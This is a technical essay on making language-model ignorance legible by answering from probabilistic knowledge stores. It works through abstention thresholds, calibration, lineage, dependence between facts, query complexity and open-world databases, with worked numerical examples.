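# Language models that answer from explicit stores of uncertain knowledge

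## The proposal and the six claims it rests on

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. In doing so, it acquires facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. These facts are spread across the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can look up an entry for "Paris" in them. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up.

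One proposal for making such systems easier to trust is to move facts out of the model and into a knowledge store, a collection of separately stored facts that people and programs can read, query and edit. Each fact would have a probability, and the model would answer from the store instead of from its weights. Someone who doubted an answer could then look up which facts it was based on, how likely each was to be true, and what the system had searched for and not found.

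### One question, without a store and with one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A user who asked once would have seen a single date and no sign that the model would give a different one if asked again.

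Birthdays are hard for language models because they follow no pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained only to predict the next word should get at least roughly as large a share of such facts wrong as the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, though later stages of training can lower the rate. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because these appear so often. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which describes a model designed to keep its facts outside its weights, similarly reports that recall depends on the size of the model and on how often the fact appeared in its training text.

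Current models recall many facts, and some often decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it answered roughly 59% of questions correctly and under 5% incorrectly, and left most of the rest unanswered.

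So the guessing is curable, but a reader who sees only one answer still can't tell a recalled fact from a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) removed a needed detail from questions and put them to five models. Each model asked for clarification in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. The wrong guesses included a hedge no more often than other wrong answers did, and only a handful of answers stated the assumption behind them.

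One way to probe a model from outside is to ask it the same question twice. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice, and withheld the answer when the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. For GPT-5, a score that deducts one point per error rose from 0.05 to 0.28, while the share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Repetition therefore detects doubt, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently and tells the user nothing about the cause of the doubt. Another way is to extract the model's beliefs in bulk. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) presents a tool that questions a model on a topic and builds a browsable store from its replies, which qualifies the claim that nobody can look up what a model knows. The store is a lower bound on the model's beliefs, since the replies depend on how the prompts are worded, and it deliberately includes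 false beliefs. Because the store is a copy, correcting an entry in it does not correct the model.

A system with a store can look up the answer to the birthday question. Such stores usually hold triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A knowledge graph is a store of triples seen as a network, with people, places and things as nodes and named relations as links. *KARLA* (2026) trains a language model to query a knowledge graph while it writes. The model produces a special marker that triggers a query, and the graph supplies the factual value. Anyone can then check the date in the answer against a specific triple, or change the triple without retraining the model. They can also see if the graph holds no date of birth for Kalai. If the triple came with a probability and a source, they might learn that the date rests on a single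 conference biography and has a 0.6 chance of being right.

KARLA is a strict form of retrieval-augmented generation, a much more common practice that fetches text or facts and places them in the prompt before the model answers. With ordinary retrieved text, the reader gets passages and an answer, and has to work out which sentence supports which part of the answer. The source of a span copied from a triple is easier to identify, but a perfect match with the store proves only that the store contains the fact, not that the fact is true. Most knowledge graphs also lack probabilities. As Soru (2026) writes in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, they can model ignorance but not degrees of belief.

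### Four meanings of "I don't know"

The proposal aims for legible ignorance, which means that an outsider can see which facts an answer used, how uncertain they are and what was missing. This requires more than abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention, lists unanswerable questions, insufficient context, conflicting knowledge and low confidence among the grounds for abstaining. A model can answer "I don't know" for any of these reasons, and they call for different next steps.

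When a doctor asks a hospital's store whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, the fact may be missing because nobody asked the patient. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (2026) distinguishes this case from three others: the patient reported no allergies, a test was negative, or there is an allergy list that this system can't reach. A program that turns all four into "no known allergies" erases a difference that matters for the patient's safety.

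The fact may also be in the store but uncertain. Suppose the store holds (patient, allergic to, penicillin) with a probability of 0.6, because the only evidence is the patient's memory of a childhood rash. The doctor can take the possible allergy into account, and a test might show whether the patient has it.

A third possibility is that the sources conflict, as when a referral letter records a severe reaction but a later test comes back negative. A single probability hides this conflict almost completely. Dempster–Shafer theory, which *InfoGatherer* (2026) uses, spreads a total mass of 1 over sets of possible answers, and represents complete ignorance by putting all of it on the set of every answer. Suppose the letter puts 0.9 on "allergic", the test puts 0.9 on "not allergic", and each leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Multiplying the masses gives 0.81 for the contradictory combination and 0.09 for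 each answer, with 0.01 still uncommitted. The standard rule then discards the 0.81 and divides the remainder by 0.19, which gives about 0.47 for each answer, close to the even odds someone with no evidence might give. *InfoGatherer* tracks the discarded mass as a separate signal because only that mass shows that two strong sources disagree.

Not every disagreement is a conflict in this sense, either. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) gives the example of "CI" in police work, which can validly mean "confidential informant" or "circle inspector". The right response in that case is to give both meanings.

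Finally, the store may be unable to express the question. If its only relation is "allergic to", it can't record whether the patient would tolerate a small dose under supervision, and adding more "allergic to" triples won't help. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for systems that translate questions into database queries, similarly distinguishes gaps in the schema, which defines the kinds of thing the database can record, from gaps in knowledge of the domain. When a relation is missing, the doctor has reason to consult another source instead of searching further, as she would for a missing fact.

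These four cases cover defects in the store, but questions can be defective too. *RefusalBench* (2025) lists missing information (no name for the chief executive) and contradiction (revenue of both $10 million and $12 million), but also questions with a false premise, such as one about a company's non-existent "Mars division". A good store might expose the false premise if it can show that the company has no such division, not merely that none is on record.

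### When to answer

Once an answer has a probability, the decision to give it or withhold it is a matter of arithmetic. Let a right answer gain 1 point, a wrong answer lose c points, and an abstention score 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p), and this is positive exactly when

p > c/(1 + c).

For c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, for c = 3 it is 0.75, and for c = 9 it is 0.9. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces the idea of a reject option to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. Whoever bears the consequences of an error should choose c. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing an acronym's expansion, which does little harm, with inventing an elevator's capacity limit.

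The penalty can change which system scores higher. With c = 3, the recall figures above give Claude Fable 5.1 about 2 points per hundred questions (68 minus three times 22) and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. The comparison is rough because the benchmark did not ask either model to answer under that penalty.

Telling a model the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the rule requires p and the model may not have it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models on an equivalent scoring rule, warns that such a rule provides an incentive but no information about the true chance of success. Kalai and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than always answering "I don't know".

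A store is supposed to supply p, so the system's score depends on whether the stored probabilities are accurate. Suppose c = 3 and the store gives 0.8 for a group of facts of which only 60% are true. The system answers, expecting to gain 0.2 points per question, but loses 0.6 on average. If the store instead gives 0.7 for facts that are true 90% of the time, the system doesn't answer and misses an expected gain of 0.6 points per question.

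Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which the forecast was 80%. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. If 60% of the facts in a store are true and every fact is assigned a probability of 0.6, the store is perfectly calibrated, but a model relying on it would never answer at c = 3. The probabilities must also distinguish facts that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely.

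### What Cyc offers, and what it cost

People wanted knowledge they could inspect long before there were language models, and recent proposals by Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio share that aim. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in the 1980s, went furthest in writing common sense down by hand in formal logic. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) use Cyc to argue that a trustworthy system needs explicit knowledge, a visible line of reasoning, and provenance for every step, meaning a record of the source of each fact and rule. Two of their sixteen requirements come close to legible ignorance. The system should be able to answer a series of "why?" questions down to its basic premises, and it should have a realistic model of what it does and doesn't know.

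In their worked example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the program must decide whether the person is smiling. It can use rules such as these: a daughter is one of a person's children, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling, combines statements two at a time, and reaches a contradiction after about half a dozen steps. It therefore rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling. The chain of steps is the explanation, and a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

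Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that most of these rules are only true by default; some people, for example, don't smile when they are happy. Cyc handles exceptions by gathering arguments for and against an answer and preferring some over others, such as the more specific over the more general. The threshold rule also needs a probability, which a probabilistic store would add to Cyc. If an argument has six independent premises, each true 95% of the time, the chance that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 0.735. That is just below the 0.75 required at a penalty of 3, even though every step looks fine to someone reading the chain.

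Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc took 2,000 person-years of work, for tens of millions of assertions. Reasoning is very slow in a logic rich enough to express everything people say in English, so Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. Its general theorem prover timed out on over a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off. Most other projects accept a simpler language, such as that of knowledge graphs, which Lenat and Marcus dismiss as "baby-talk". Their criticism has some merit, because a single triple can record the capital of France but can't express what one government wants another to fear about a third.

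They expect future systems to combine the two approaches, with a language model to translate between English and logic. In their own trial, GPT-3 mistranslated a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, producing a formula in which the date touched the object. GPT-3 is long out of date, but in any design of this kind, a mistranslation can still lead the store to return a correct answer to a question the user did not ask. The essay argues from examples and offers no measured comparison of accuracy. It makes a good case that auditable reasoning is possible at scale, but a weaker case that auditable answers are more often right.

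### The argument in six claims

For a language model with a probabilistic store to have legible ignorance, six things must be true.

1. A stored probability has a definite meaning. The 0.6 beside the penicillin triple could be the chance that the patient is allergic, the confidence of the program that read the patient's file, or the share of documents that agree. Only the first of these belongs in the threshold rule.

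2. A missing fact is distinguishable from a false one. Lenat and Marcus count this among the basic skills of deduction: failing to conclude that something is true differs from concluding that it is false.

3. The stored numbers are right. They must match the frequencies, and they must separate reliable facts from unreliable ones.

4. The answer really comes from the store. The model still has parametric knowledge, and it may write a date from its weights while a triple with the same date, or a different one, sits in view.

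5. The system abstains when the store does not support an answer. An empty result helps nobody if the model then fills the gap with a guess.

6. A person can check all this. Cyc can produce arguments a hundred steps long, and a complete trace is of little use to a doctor with two minutes to read it.

A failure of the fourth claim would do more damage than poor numbers. Even with poor numbers, a user can still see which facts an answer used and check their sources. If the fourth claim fails, the answer comes with evidence that played no part in producing it, which may leave the user worse off than having no store at all.

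## What the probability of a stored fact means

The first claim requires the 0.6 beside the penicillin triple to have a definite meaning, and the theory of probabilistic databases provides one. A possible world is a complete assignment of true or false to the facts. A probabilistic database gives each possible world a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a fact is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true, and the probability of "yes" to a question is the total probability of the worlds in which the answer is yes. In this theory, the 0.6 is the total probability of the worlds in which the patient is allergic, which is the number used in the threshold rule.

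The definition does not specify where the probability should come from. *Query Processing on Probabilistic Data* (Van den Broeck and Suciu, 2017), a survey of the field, gives the example of a program that extracts the names of chief executives from the web. The program assigns 60% confidence to the claim that David runs a company called PestBye, and the database records this as a probability of 0.6. Calculations using this number are mathematically valid, but their results can be taken at face value only if the program's confidence is calibrated.

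### From single facts to whole worlds

No store can list all its possible worlds, because thirty uncertain facts already have more than a billion. Stores therefore keep one probability per fact, but these don't determine the probabilities of the worlds. In another of Van den Broeck and Suciu's examples, Alice works at Pixar with probability 0.2 and Carol works at the University of Pennsylvania with probability 0.7. With those same two stored numbers, the probability that both facts are true could be 0.10 or 0.14, among other values.

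The usual solution is to assume that the facts are independent. In a tuple-independent probabilistic database (a tuple is a row in a table, here a single fact), each fact is true with its own probability p, regardless of which others are true. The probability of a world is the product of p for each stored fact that is true in it and 1 − p for each one that is false. Facts absent from the store get probability 0, which is also a strong assumption.

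Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2016), in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, illustrate this with a small store of film roles and celebrity couples. It has twelve uncertain facts and therefore 4,096 possible worlds. The question is whether some couple starred in the same film. Only one couple in the store could make the answer yes, and it depends on three facts:

- (Brad Pitt, acted in, Mr. & Mrs. Smith), with probability 0.5
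- (Angelina Jolie, acted in, Mr. & Mrs. Smith), with probability 0.7
- (Brad Pitt, couple with, Angelina Jolie), with probability 0.8

All three facts are true in 512 of the worlds. The other nine facts take every combination of values across those worlds, so the products of their probabilities sum to 1, and the total probability of the 512 worlds is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. Even at a penalty of 1, the system shouldn't say yes. "No" is correct with probability 0.72, so the system could say no as long as the penalty is below about 2.6.

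### What lineage adds

The number 0.28 alone gives a doubtful reader nothing to check. Lineage is the logical formula recording which stored facts an answer was derived from. In this case it is

Pitt's role AND Jolie's role AND the couple.

To build such a formula, a program replaces "there is some x" in the question with an OR over everything x could be, and "for every x" with an AND. It then deletes the combinations that need a fact the store doesn't hold. The probability that the formula is true is the probability of the answer. Ordinary database software can do most of this. Van den Broeck and Suciu describe Perm, a system by Glavic and Alonso, which rewrites a query so that the database returns each answer with every combination of rows that produces it.

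The formula also shows how much the answer's probability depends on each fact. If the probability of Pitt's role rises by a small amount, the answer's probability rises by 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 times that amount. The rate for Jolie's role is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for the couple it is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. In this example, each rate is also the probability the answer would have if someone confirmed that fact. Confirming Pitt's role would double the answer's probability from 0.28 to 0.56, and refuting any of the three facts would reduce it to 0.

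Someone with time for one check should therefore start with Pitt's role. The rate alone is not always enough to decide, since a fact with a high rate and a probability of 0.999 is hardly worth checking. A better measure is the average change a check would produce, which is 2p(1 − p) times the rate. This is 0.28 for Pitt's role, 0.17 for Jolie's and 0.11 for the couple, the same order as the rates.

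Changing the store can change which facts are most worth checking. The store records that Will Smith acted in *Ali* (0.9) and that "J. Smith" did too (0.6), but it doesn't list them as a couple. Suppose an editor adds that they are, with a probability of 0.9. The lineage becomes an OR of two groups of three facts. The new group has probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486, so the answer's probability rises to 1 − 0.72 × 0.514, or about 0.63. J. Smith's role is now the fact most worth checking, and the rate for Pitt's role has fallen from 0.56 to 0.29.

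Lineage covers only part of what Lenat and Marcus mean by provenance. It leads back to the stored facts, but a reader needs a separate record of sources to find the web page or document a fact came from. Without that record, the reader can't tell when two facts came from the same source, and the probability calculation can't be adjusted for it.

### Two facts from one bad page

Suppose a program copies two facts from the same web page and gives each a probability of 0.8, because one in five pages of this kind is worthless. A user asks a question whose answer is yes if at least one of the facts is true. The probability of yes is 0.8, because both facts are true if the page is sound and both are false if it is worthless. Treating the facts as independent would wrongly give 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

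The difference matters most when wrong answers carry a large penalty. At a penalty of 9 the threshold is 0.9, so the system answers, because the apparent probability is 0.96. That probability implies an average gain of 0.6 points per question, but the system loses 1 point on average. More facts from the same page make this worse, since ten of them would raise the apparent probability to 0.9999999 while the true probability stayed at 0.8.

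Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low. If the answer needs both facts, the assumption gives 0.64, but the correct figure is again 0.8. At a penalty of 3, the system would withhold an answer it should have given.

Without any assumption about how the facts are related, a system can calculate only a range for their combined probability, and the range is often too wide to use. The probability that at least one of several facts is true can't be lower than the largest of their probabilities or higher than their sum. The probability that all of them are true can't be higher than the smallest. For the film question, the stored numbers alone allow any value from 0 to 0.5. The single value of 0.28 depends on the independence assumption as much as on the data.

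Facts can also exclude one another. A person has only one birthday, but if a store holds two candidate dates at 0.5 each and treats them as independent, it gives a probability of 0.25 that both are correct and 0.25 that neither is. One remedy is to remove the world with two birthdays and rescale the other three. Each of those worlds then has a probability of 1/3, so the probability of each date falls from 0.5 to 1/3 without any new evidence. Van den Broeck and Suciu, who work through these numbers for a researcher with two possible employers, describe a better option called a block-independent disjoint table. It puts competing values in a block where at most one can be true, so each date keeps its probability of 0.5, and it treats different blocks as independent.

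### Recording the dependence

A probabilistic logic program handles the copied facts by representing their common cause as a separate fact. Such a program consists of independent uncertain facts and ordinary logical rules. Each assignment of true or false to the uncertain facts defines one world, and the rules determine what else is true in it. ProbLog is a well-known language for writing these programs. In the example above, the program would contain the uncertain fact "the page is sound", with probability 0.8, and two rules, each making one copied fact true if the page is sound. The lineage of "at least one is true" reduces to "the page is sound", so the query's probability is 0.8.

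The same approach handles partial dependence. Suppose the page is sound with probability 0.9, and each fact copied from a sound page is correct with probability 8/9. Each fact still has a probability of 0.8, but the chance that at least one is true is about 0.89, between the two earlier figures. The lineage also becomes more useful, because a reader can see from it that they should check the page.

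The main drawback is that somebody has to know about the common cause and write it down. This is feasible when two facts have the same web address in their source field, but much harder when they come from two newspapers that rewrote the same press release.

Markov logic requires less knowledge of causes. Its rules are only tendencies, such as "friends of smokers usually smoke", and each has a weight. A world's weight is the product of the weights of the facts and rules that hold in it, counting a rule once for every case in which it is satisfied. The world's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all worlds. If no rules affect a fact, a probability of 0.8 gives it odds of 4 to 1 and therefore a weight of 4.

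Suppose the store links the two copied facts with a rule of weight 10 that they are either both true or both false. The world with both facts has a weight of 4 × 4 × 10 = 160, the two worlds with only one fact have 4 each, and the world with neither has 10, for a total of 178. The probability that at least one fact is true is 168/178, or 0.94. But each fact alone now has a probability of 164/178, or 0.92, even though the rule was meant only to link them. If the rule is made absolute, the probability that at least one is true is 16/17, which is still 0.94. The calculation treats the facts as two pieces of evidence that happen to agree. Someone would have to reduce the weight of each fact from 4 to 2 to get back to 0.8.

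This is a serious drawback for a store meant to show people how likely a fact is. Van den Broeck and Suciu acknowledge that Markov logic carries "a risk of being uninterpretable", since rules can partly undo each other and a rule with a higher weight than another isn't necessarily more probable. Adding rules also means that the total weight is no longer a simple product, so every probability is harder to compute.

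They also show that any set of Markov logic rules can be translated into independent facts plus a strict constraint, with every probability then calculated on the condition that the constraint holds. Assuming independence therefore limits what a store can express less than it first appears. Few stores do this translation in practice, though. *Independence in Infinite Probabilistic Databases* (Grohe and Lindner, 2022) lists Google's Knowledge Vault, NELL and DeepDive, which build large stores from text, as systems that work directly under the independence assumption.

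The first claim therefore holds for a single fact if its probability is calibrated. It holds for an answer that combines several facts only to the extent that the store records how those facts depend on each other.

### Which questions are easy to compute

Some questions are hard to answer even when the facts are independent. Adding up the worlds one by one takes too long for a large store, so a system needs a shortcut, and shortcuts exist for some questions but probably not for others. Conjunctive queries ask whether some set of people or things satisfies several conditions at once. Dalvi and Suciu's *The Dichotomy of Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Structures* proves that each such query either can be evaluated in time polynomial in the size of the database or is #P-hard.

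#P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. A polynomial-time method for one would prove that P = NP, which is still an open question. Hardness in this sense doesn't mean that the problem is known to need exponential time.

Both kinds of question can arise in a hospital ward. The first example is whether any patient with a penicillin allergy is taking any drug. This is usually written R(x), S(x,y), where R(x) means that patient x is allergic and S(x,y) means that x takes drug y. Suppose patient A is allergic with probability 0.6 and takes two drugs with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. Patient B is allergic with probability 0.1 and certainly takes one drug.

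We can calculate the probability one patient at a time. A takes at least one drug with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and is both allergic and taking a drug with probability 0.57. For B, the probability of both is 0.1. The calculation for B uses no facts about A, so the two results are independent, and the probability that at least one patient is both allergic and taking a drug is 1 − 0.43 × 0.9, or about 0.61. The length of the calculation grows in proportion to the number of patients.

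The order of the steps matters. Database software would normally list the patient–drug pairs first, and here their probabilities are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.10. Combining these as if they were independent gives 0.71, which is wrong because it counts A's uncertain allergy twice. A plan that gives the right probability for every database is called a safe plan.

Checking whether any allergic patient is taking a drug that contains penicillin adds a third condition, T(y), for drugs that contain it, so the query becomes R(x), S(x,y), T(y). Going patient by patient no longer works, because two patients may take the same drug, and both results would then depend on whether that drug contains penicillin. Going drug by drug also fails, because one patient may take several drugs.

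Van den Broeck and Suciu give a short proof that this query is #P-hard. They treat who takes what as certain and give every allergy and every drug's content a probability of 0.5. All the remaining worlds are then equally likely, so finding the probability amounts to counting the worlds in which the answer is yes. The records of who takes what can form any network of patients and drugs, and Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that this counting problem is #P-hard.

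The test for telling such queries apart depends only on their form. A query is hierarchical if, for every two unknowns, the set of conditions that mention one contains the set that mention the other, or the two sets have nothing in common. The query R(x), S(x,y) is hierarchical because x appears in R and S, and y appears only in S. Adding T(y) makes the query non-hierarchical, because y then appears in S and T, so the two sets share S but neither contains the other.

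Every query that fails the test is #P-hard. A query that passes is guaranteed to be easy only if no relation appears in it twice. For example, "someone has a grandparent", written as R(x,y), R(y,z) where R means "is a child of", passes the test but uses R twice, and it is #P-hard.

The film question fails the test. One partner, x, appears in "x acted in z" and "x is a couple with y". The other, y, appears in "y acted in z" and "x is a couple with y", so the two lists share only the statement about the couple. With twelve facts, the answer takes only a little multiplication, but for a database of every actor and film the same question is #P-hard.

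This is less damaging to the proposal than it sounds, because many of the questions people ask a language model concern a named person, place or thing, and these often leave only one unknown. If the question names the couple, only the film is unknown, and the calculation is easy again. It is also easy in the ward example if the doctor asks about one patient. Ceylan and colleagues showed that the easy queries can be answered in time proportional to the number of stored facts.

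Questions that search the whole store are more likely to have probabilities that are hard to compute, and those that follow chains of unlimited length always do. An example is whether a faulty part is inside any product on sale, through any number of "part of" links. *The Dichotomy of Evaluating Homomorphism-Closed Queries on Probabilistic Graphs* (2019) covers a broad class of queries that includes these, on stores of two-place relations such as knowledge graphs. It proves that computing a query's probability is #P-hard whenever no fixed limit on the number of links would be enough, even if every stored probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

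### What approximation offers

A system can often do without the exact probability. The simplest way to approximate it is to generate a random world from the stored probabilities, check whether the answer is yes in that world, repeat this many times and report the share of yeses. By the standard error bounds that Van den Broeck and Suciu give, with 4,000 random worlds the estimate for the film answer has at least a 97% chance of falling between about 0.25 and 0.31. The number of worlds needed doesn't grow with the number of facts in the store.

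The number of sampled worlds needed grows as the answer becomes less likely. For an answer with a probability of 0.0001, the same relative precision would take over 11 million worlds. In 1983, Karp and Luby devised a better sampling method, which runs in polynomial time however small the probability, as long as the lineage is an OR of ANDs. All conjunctive queries have lineage of this form, including the #P-hard ones. Dalvi and Suciu's system, MystiQ, used an exact plan where it could find one and random sampling otherwise. They report that queries took seconds with an exact plan and minutes with sampling.

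Another approach is to calculate bounds. *Probabilistic Databases for All* (Suciu, 2020) explains that if no relation appears twice in a conjunctive query, any plan, even an incorrect one, gives a result at least as high as the true probability. The incorrect 0.71 for the ward is therefore a valid upper bound. The same plan gives a lower bound if the probability of each fact it counts more than once is reduced first. Patient A's allergy is counted twice, so its 0.6 becomes 1 − √0.4, or about 0.37, and the plan then returns 0.51.

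The true probability therefore lies between 0.51 and 0.71, which is precise enough for some decisions. The system can answer at a penalty of 1 and should abstain at a penalty of 3. It needs a better estimate only when the threshold falls inside the interval, such as the threshold of 0.67 for a penalty of 2.

Exact methods can become impractical on the hard queries. One common technique turns the lineage into a decision diagram, a flow chart that checks the facts in a fixed order. Suciu cites a proof that for any query that fails the hierarchical test and uses no relation twice, the diagram needs at least (2ⁿ − 1)/n nodes for a database with n people or things. For n = 100, that is more than 10²⁸ nodes. The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it applies only to this technique.

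Approximation can also fail when a store records dependence between facts as strict constraints. A strict constraint usually requires something to hold for every x. Its lineage is then an AND of ORs, for which Karp and Luby's method doesn't work, and even approximating the constraint's probability is NP-hard in general. In 2020 Suciu named the lack of methods for hard queries as the main reason probabilistic databases had not led to commercial systems, and considered the problem especially severe when constraints express dependence between facts.

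Treating a shared source as a fact of its own avoids this difficulty. The fact "the page is sound" adds one condition to each AND in the lineage, so sampling keeps its guarantee. A store that records each fact's source and each source's probability can correct for copied errors without adding constraints that nobody knows how to approximate.

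## How a store can tell a missing fact from a false one

The second claim requires a store to distinguish a missing fact from a false one. The probabilistic databases described so far can't do this, because they give probability 0 to every fact they don't hold. If the hospital's store has no triple linking a patient to a penicillin allergy, a query returns 0 whether the patient tested negative or nobody asked.

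### Two ways to read an absence

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defined the two assumptions that people make, usually without noticing, when a fact is missing from a store. The closed-world assumption treats the missing fact as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Under both, a fact counts as present if it follows from the store's entries and rules, even if nobody entered it.

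Reiter's example of a closed world is an airline's database. The airline enters all its flights, so if no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one can conclude that it doesn't. A store that a program has built from web pages may be incomplete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how stores represent their gaps, gives the example of asking whether Harvard has a physics department. A "no" might mean only that the store lacks the entry.

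The open-world assumption also has a drawback, which Reiter shows with a school that has four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. Two of the teachers are recorded as teaching student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, a closed-world system returns the other two, as most people would. An open-world system returns nobody, because the store does not rule out that all four teach B. To record the school's teaching fully, Reiter has to add eight negative facts to the four positive ones, and in a large store the negative facts would vastly outnumber the positive ones. Razniewski and colleagues observe that a store of positive facts can never support the answer "no" under the open-world assumption, while the closed-world assumption produces "no" even where the answer should be "unknown".

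The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose the hospital's store records that a patient is on ward B or ward V, but not which. Neither "the patient is on ward B" nor "the patient is on ward V" follows from the store, so the assumption treats both as false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proves that a consistent store avoids this problem if none of its entries or rules joins positive conclusions with "or". Plain triples and ordinary if–then rules meet that condition.

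### Where the zeros come from

A tuple-independent database makes the closed-world assumption, so any fact it doesn't contain has probability zero. Ceylan and colleagues argue that this clashes with how people build large stores. In NELL, which continuously adds facts from the web, they found that 99% of the stored facts had a probability above 0.91. The share is this high because systems of this kind discard facts whose probability falls below a cut-off, not because NELL was nearly always confident. If such a system drops a fact it considers 60% likely, that fact has probability zero in every later query, just like a fact for which there was never any evidence.

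A store has to discard facts because the complete tables would be too large. For the sibling relation alone, a table giving the probability that any two of 7 billion people are siblings would have 7 billion × 7 billion entries. At four bytes each, that comes to 196 exabytes, about a hundred times Google's estimated storage capacity when Ceylan and colleagues wrote in 2016.

Giving missing facts probability 0 also conflicts with the way such systems learn. By Bayes' rule, a fact that starts with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever evidence arrives. NELL keeps adding new facts, so 0 can't be the probability it should have assigned them beforehand.

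A single zero can also spoil the evaluation of a useful rule. Ceylan and colleagues test a rule that predicts two people are co-stars if they are a couple and have appeared in the same film. They use two pairs of real co-stars, but the store lacks one fact about one of the pairs, so the rule gives that pair a probability of 0. The rule's score is the product of its probabilities for the test pairs, so the whole score is 0 however well the rule does on the other pair.

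### An interval in place of a zero

Ceylan and colleagues propose an open-world probabilistic database, in which each absent fact may have any probability from 0 to a chosen limit, λ. A λ-completion assigns one such value to each absent fact, producing an ordinary probabilistic database that gives each question one probability. Different completions give different probabilities, so the system reports the interval from the lowest to the highest.

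For a question about a single fact, this distinguishes a missing fact from a false one, as the second claim requires. If nobody has recorded anything about the patient and penicillin, the interval runs from 0 to λ. If a doctor has entered the allergy with probability 0 after a conclusive test, the interval contains only 0.

The film table from the previous section, which covers four films, shows what happens when a question needs several facts. The store has Will Smith in *Ali* (0.9) and *Shark Tale* (0.8), and J. Smith in *Ali* (0.6), but it doesn't list them as a couple. In this example λ is 0.3, and the question is whether they are a couple who starred in the same film. The lower bound on the probability is 0, because the absent couple fact may have probability 0.

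The upper bound comes from giving every absent fact a probability of 0.3. Both actors are in *Ali* with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which leaves a 0.46 chance that they did not share that film. For *Shark Tale* the chance of not sharing it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. The store links neither of them to the other two films, so for each of those it is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The upper bound is therefore

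0.3 × (1 − 0.46 × 0.76 × 0.91 × 0.91) ≈ 0.21.

The store holds nothing relevant about Thornton and Aniston, two other actors in the table. Each of the four films contributes a factor of 0.91, so the upper bound is 0.3 × (1 − 0.91⁴), or about 0.09. The closed-world assumption gives both pairs a probability of 0, even though the store contains some support for the Smiths.

An interval also changes the threshold rule. With a penalty of c for a wrong answer, the system can answer yes if the lower bound is above c/(1 + c), and no if the upper bound is below 1/(1 + c). In all other cases the best choice depends on facts that the store lacks, so the system should abstain or look elsewhere. At a penalty of 3, a "no" requires an upper bound below 0.25, and the system would answer no about both pairs. At a penalty of 9, it requires an upper bound below 0.1, so the system would still answer no about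 Thornton and Aniston but would abstain on the Smiths.

"No" is the wrong answer for the Smiths, since Will Smith and Jada Pinkett Smith were married when they both appeared in *Ali*. The system makes this mistake at a penalty of 3 because λ is set too low. Ceylan and colleagues interpret λ as the probability below which the store discards facts. The lowest probability in the film table is 0.5, and if that reflects the cut-off, λ should be 0.5. The upper bounds then rise to 0.42 and 0.34, and the system abstains on both pairs.

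Setting λ in this way makes the system cautious, and for some stores very uninformative. If NELL's cut-off was near 0.9, as its stored probabilities suggest, every absent fact gets an interval from 0 to about 0.9. Even that interval may be too narrow for facts on pages that the program never read, because the cut-off limits the probability only of facts that the program scored and rejected.

Missing facts matter even when the store supports an answer. For Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, setting λ = 0.3 widens the earlier probability of 0.28 to an interval from 0.28 to 0.49, mainly because Pitt might also have been in *Shark Tale*, where the store gives Jolie a role with probability 0.9. The system can now safely answer no only when the penalty is below about 1.06, down from 2.6.

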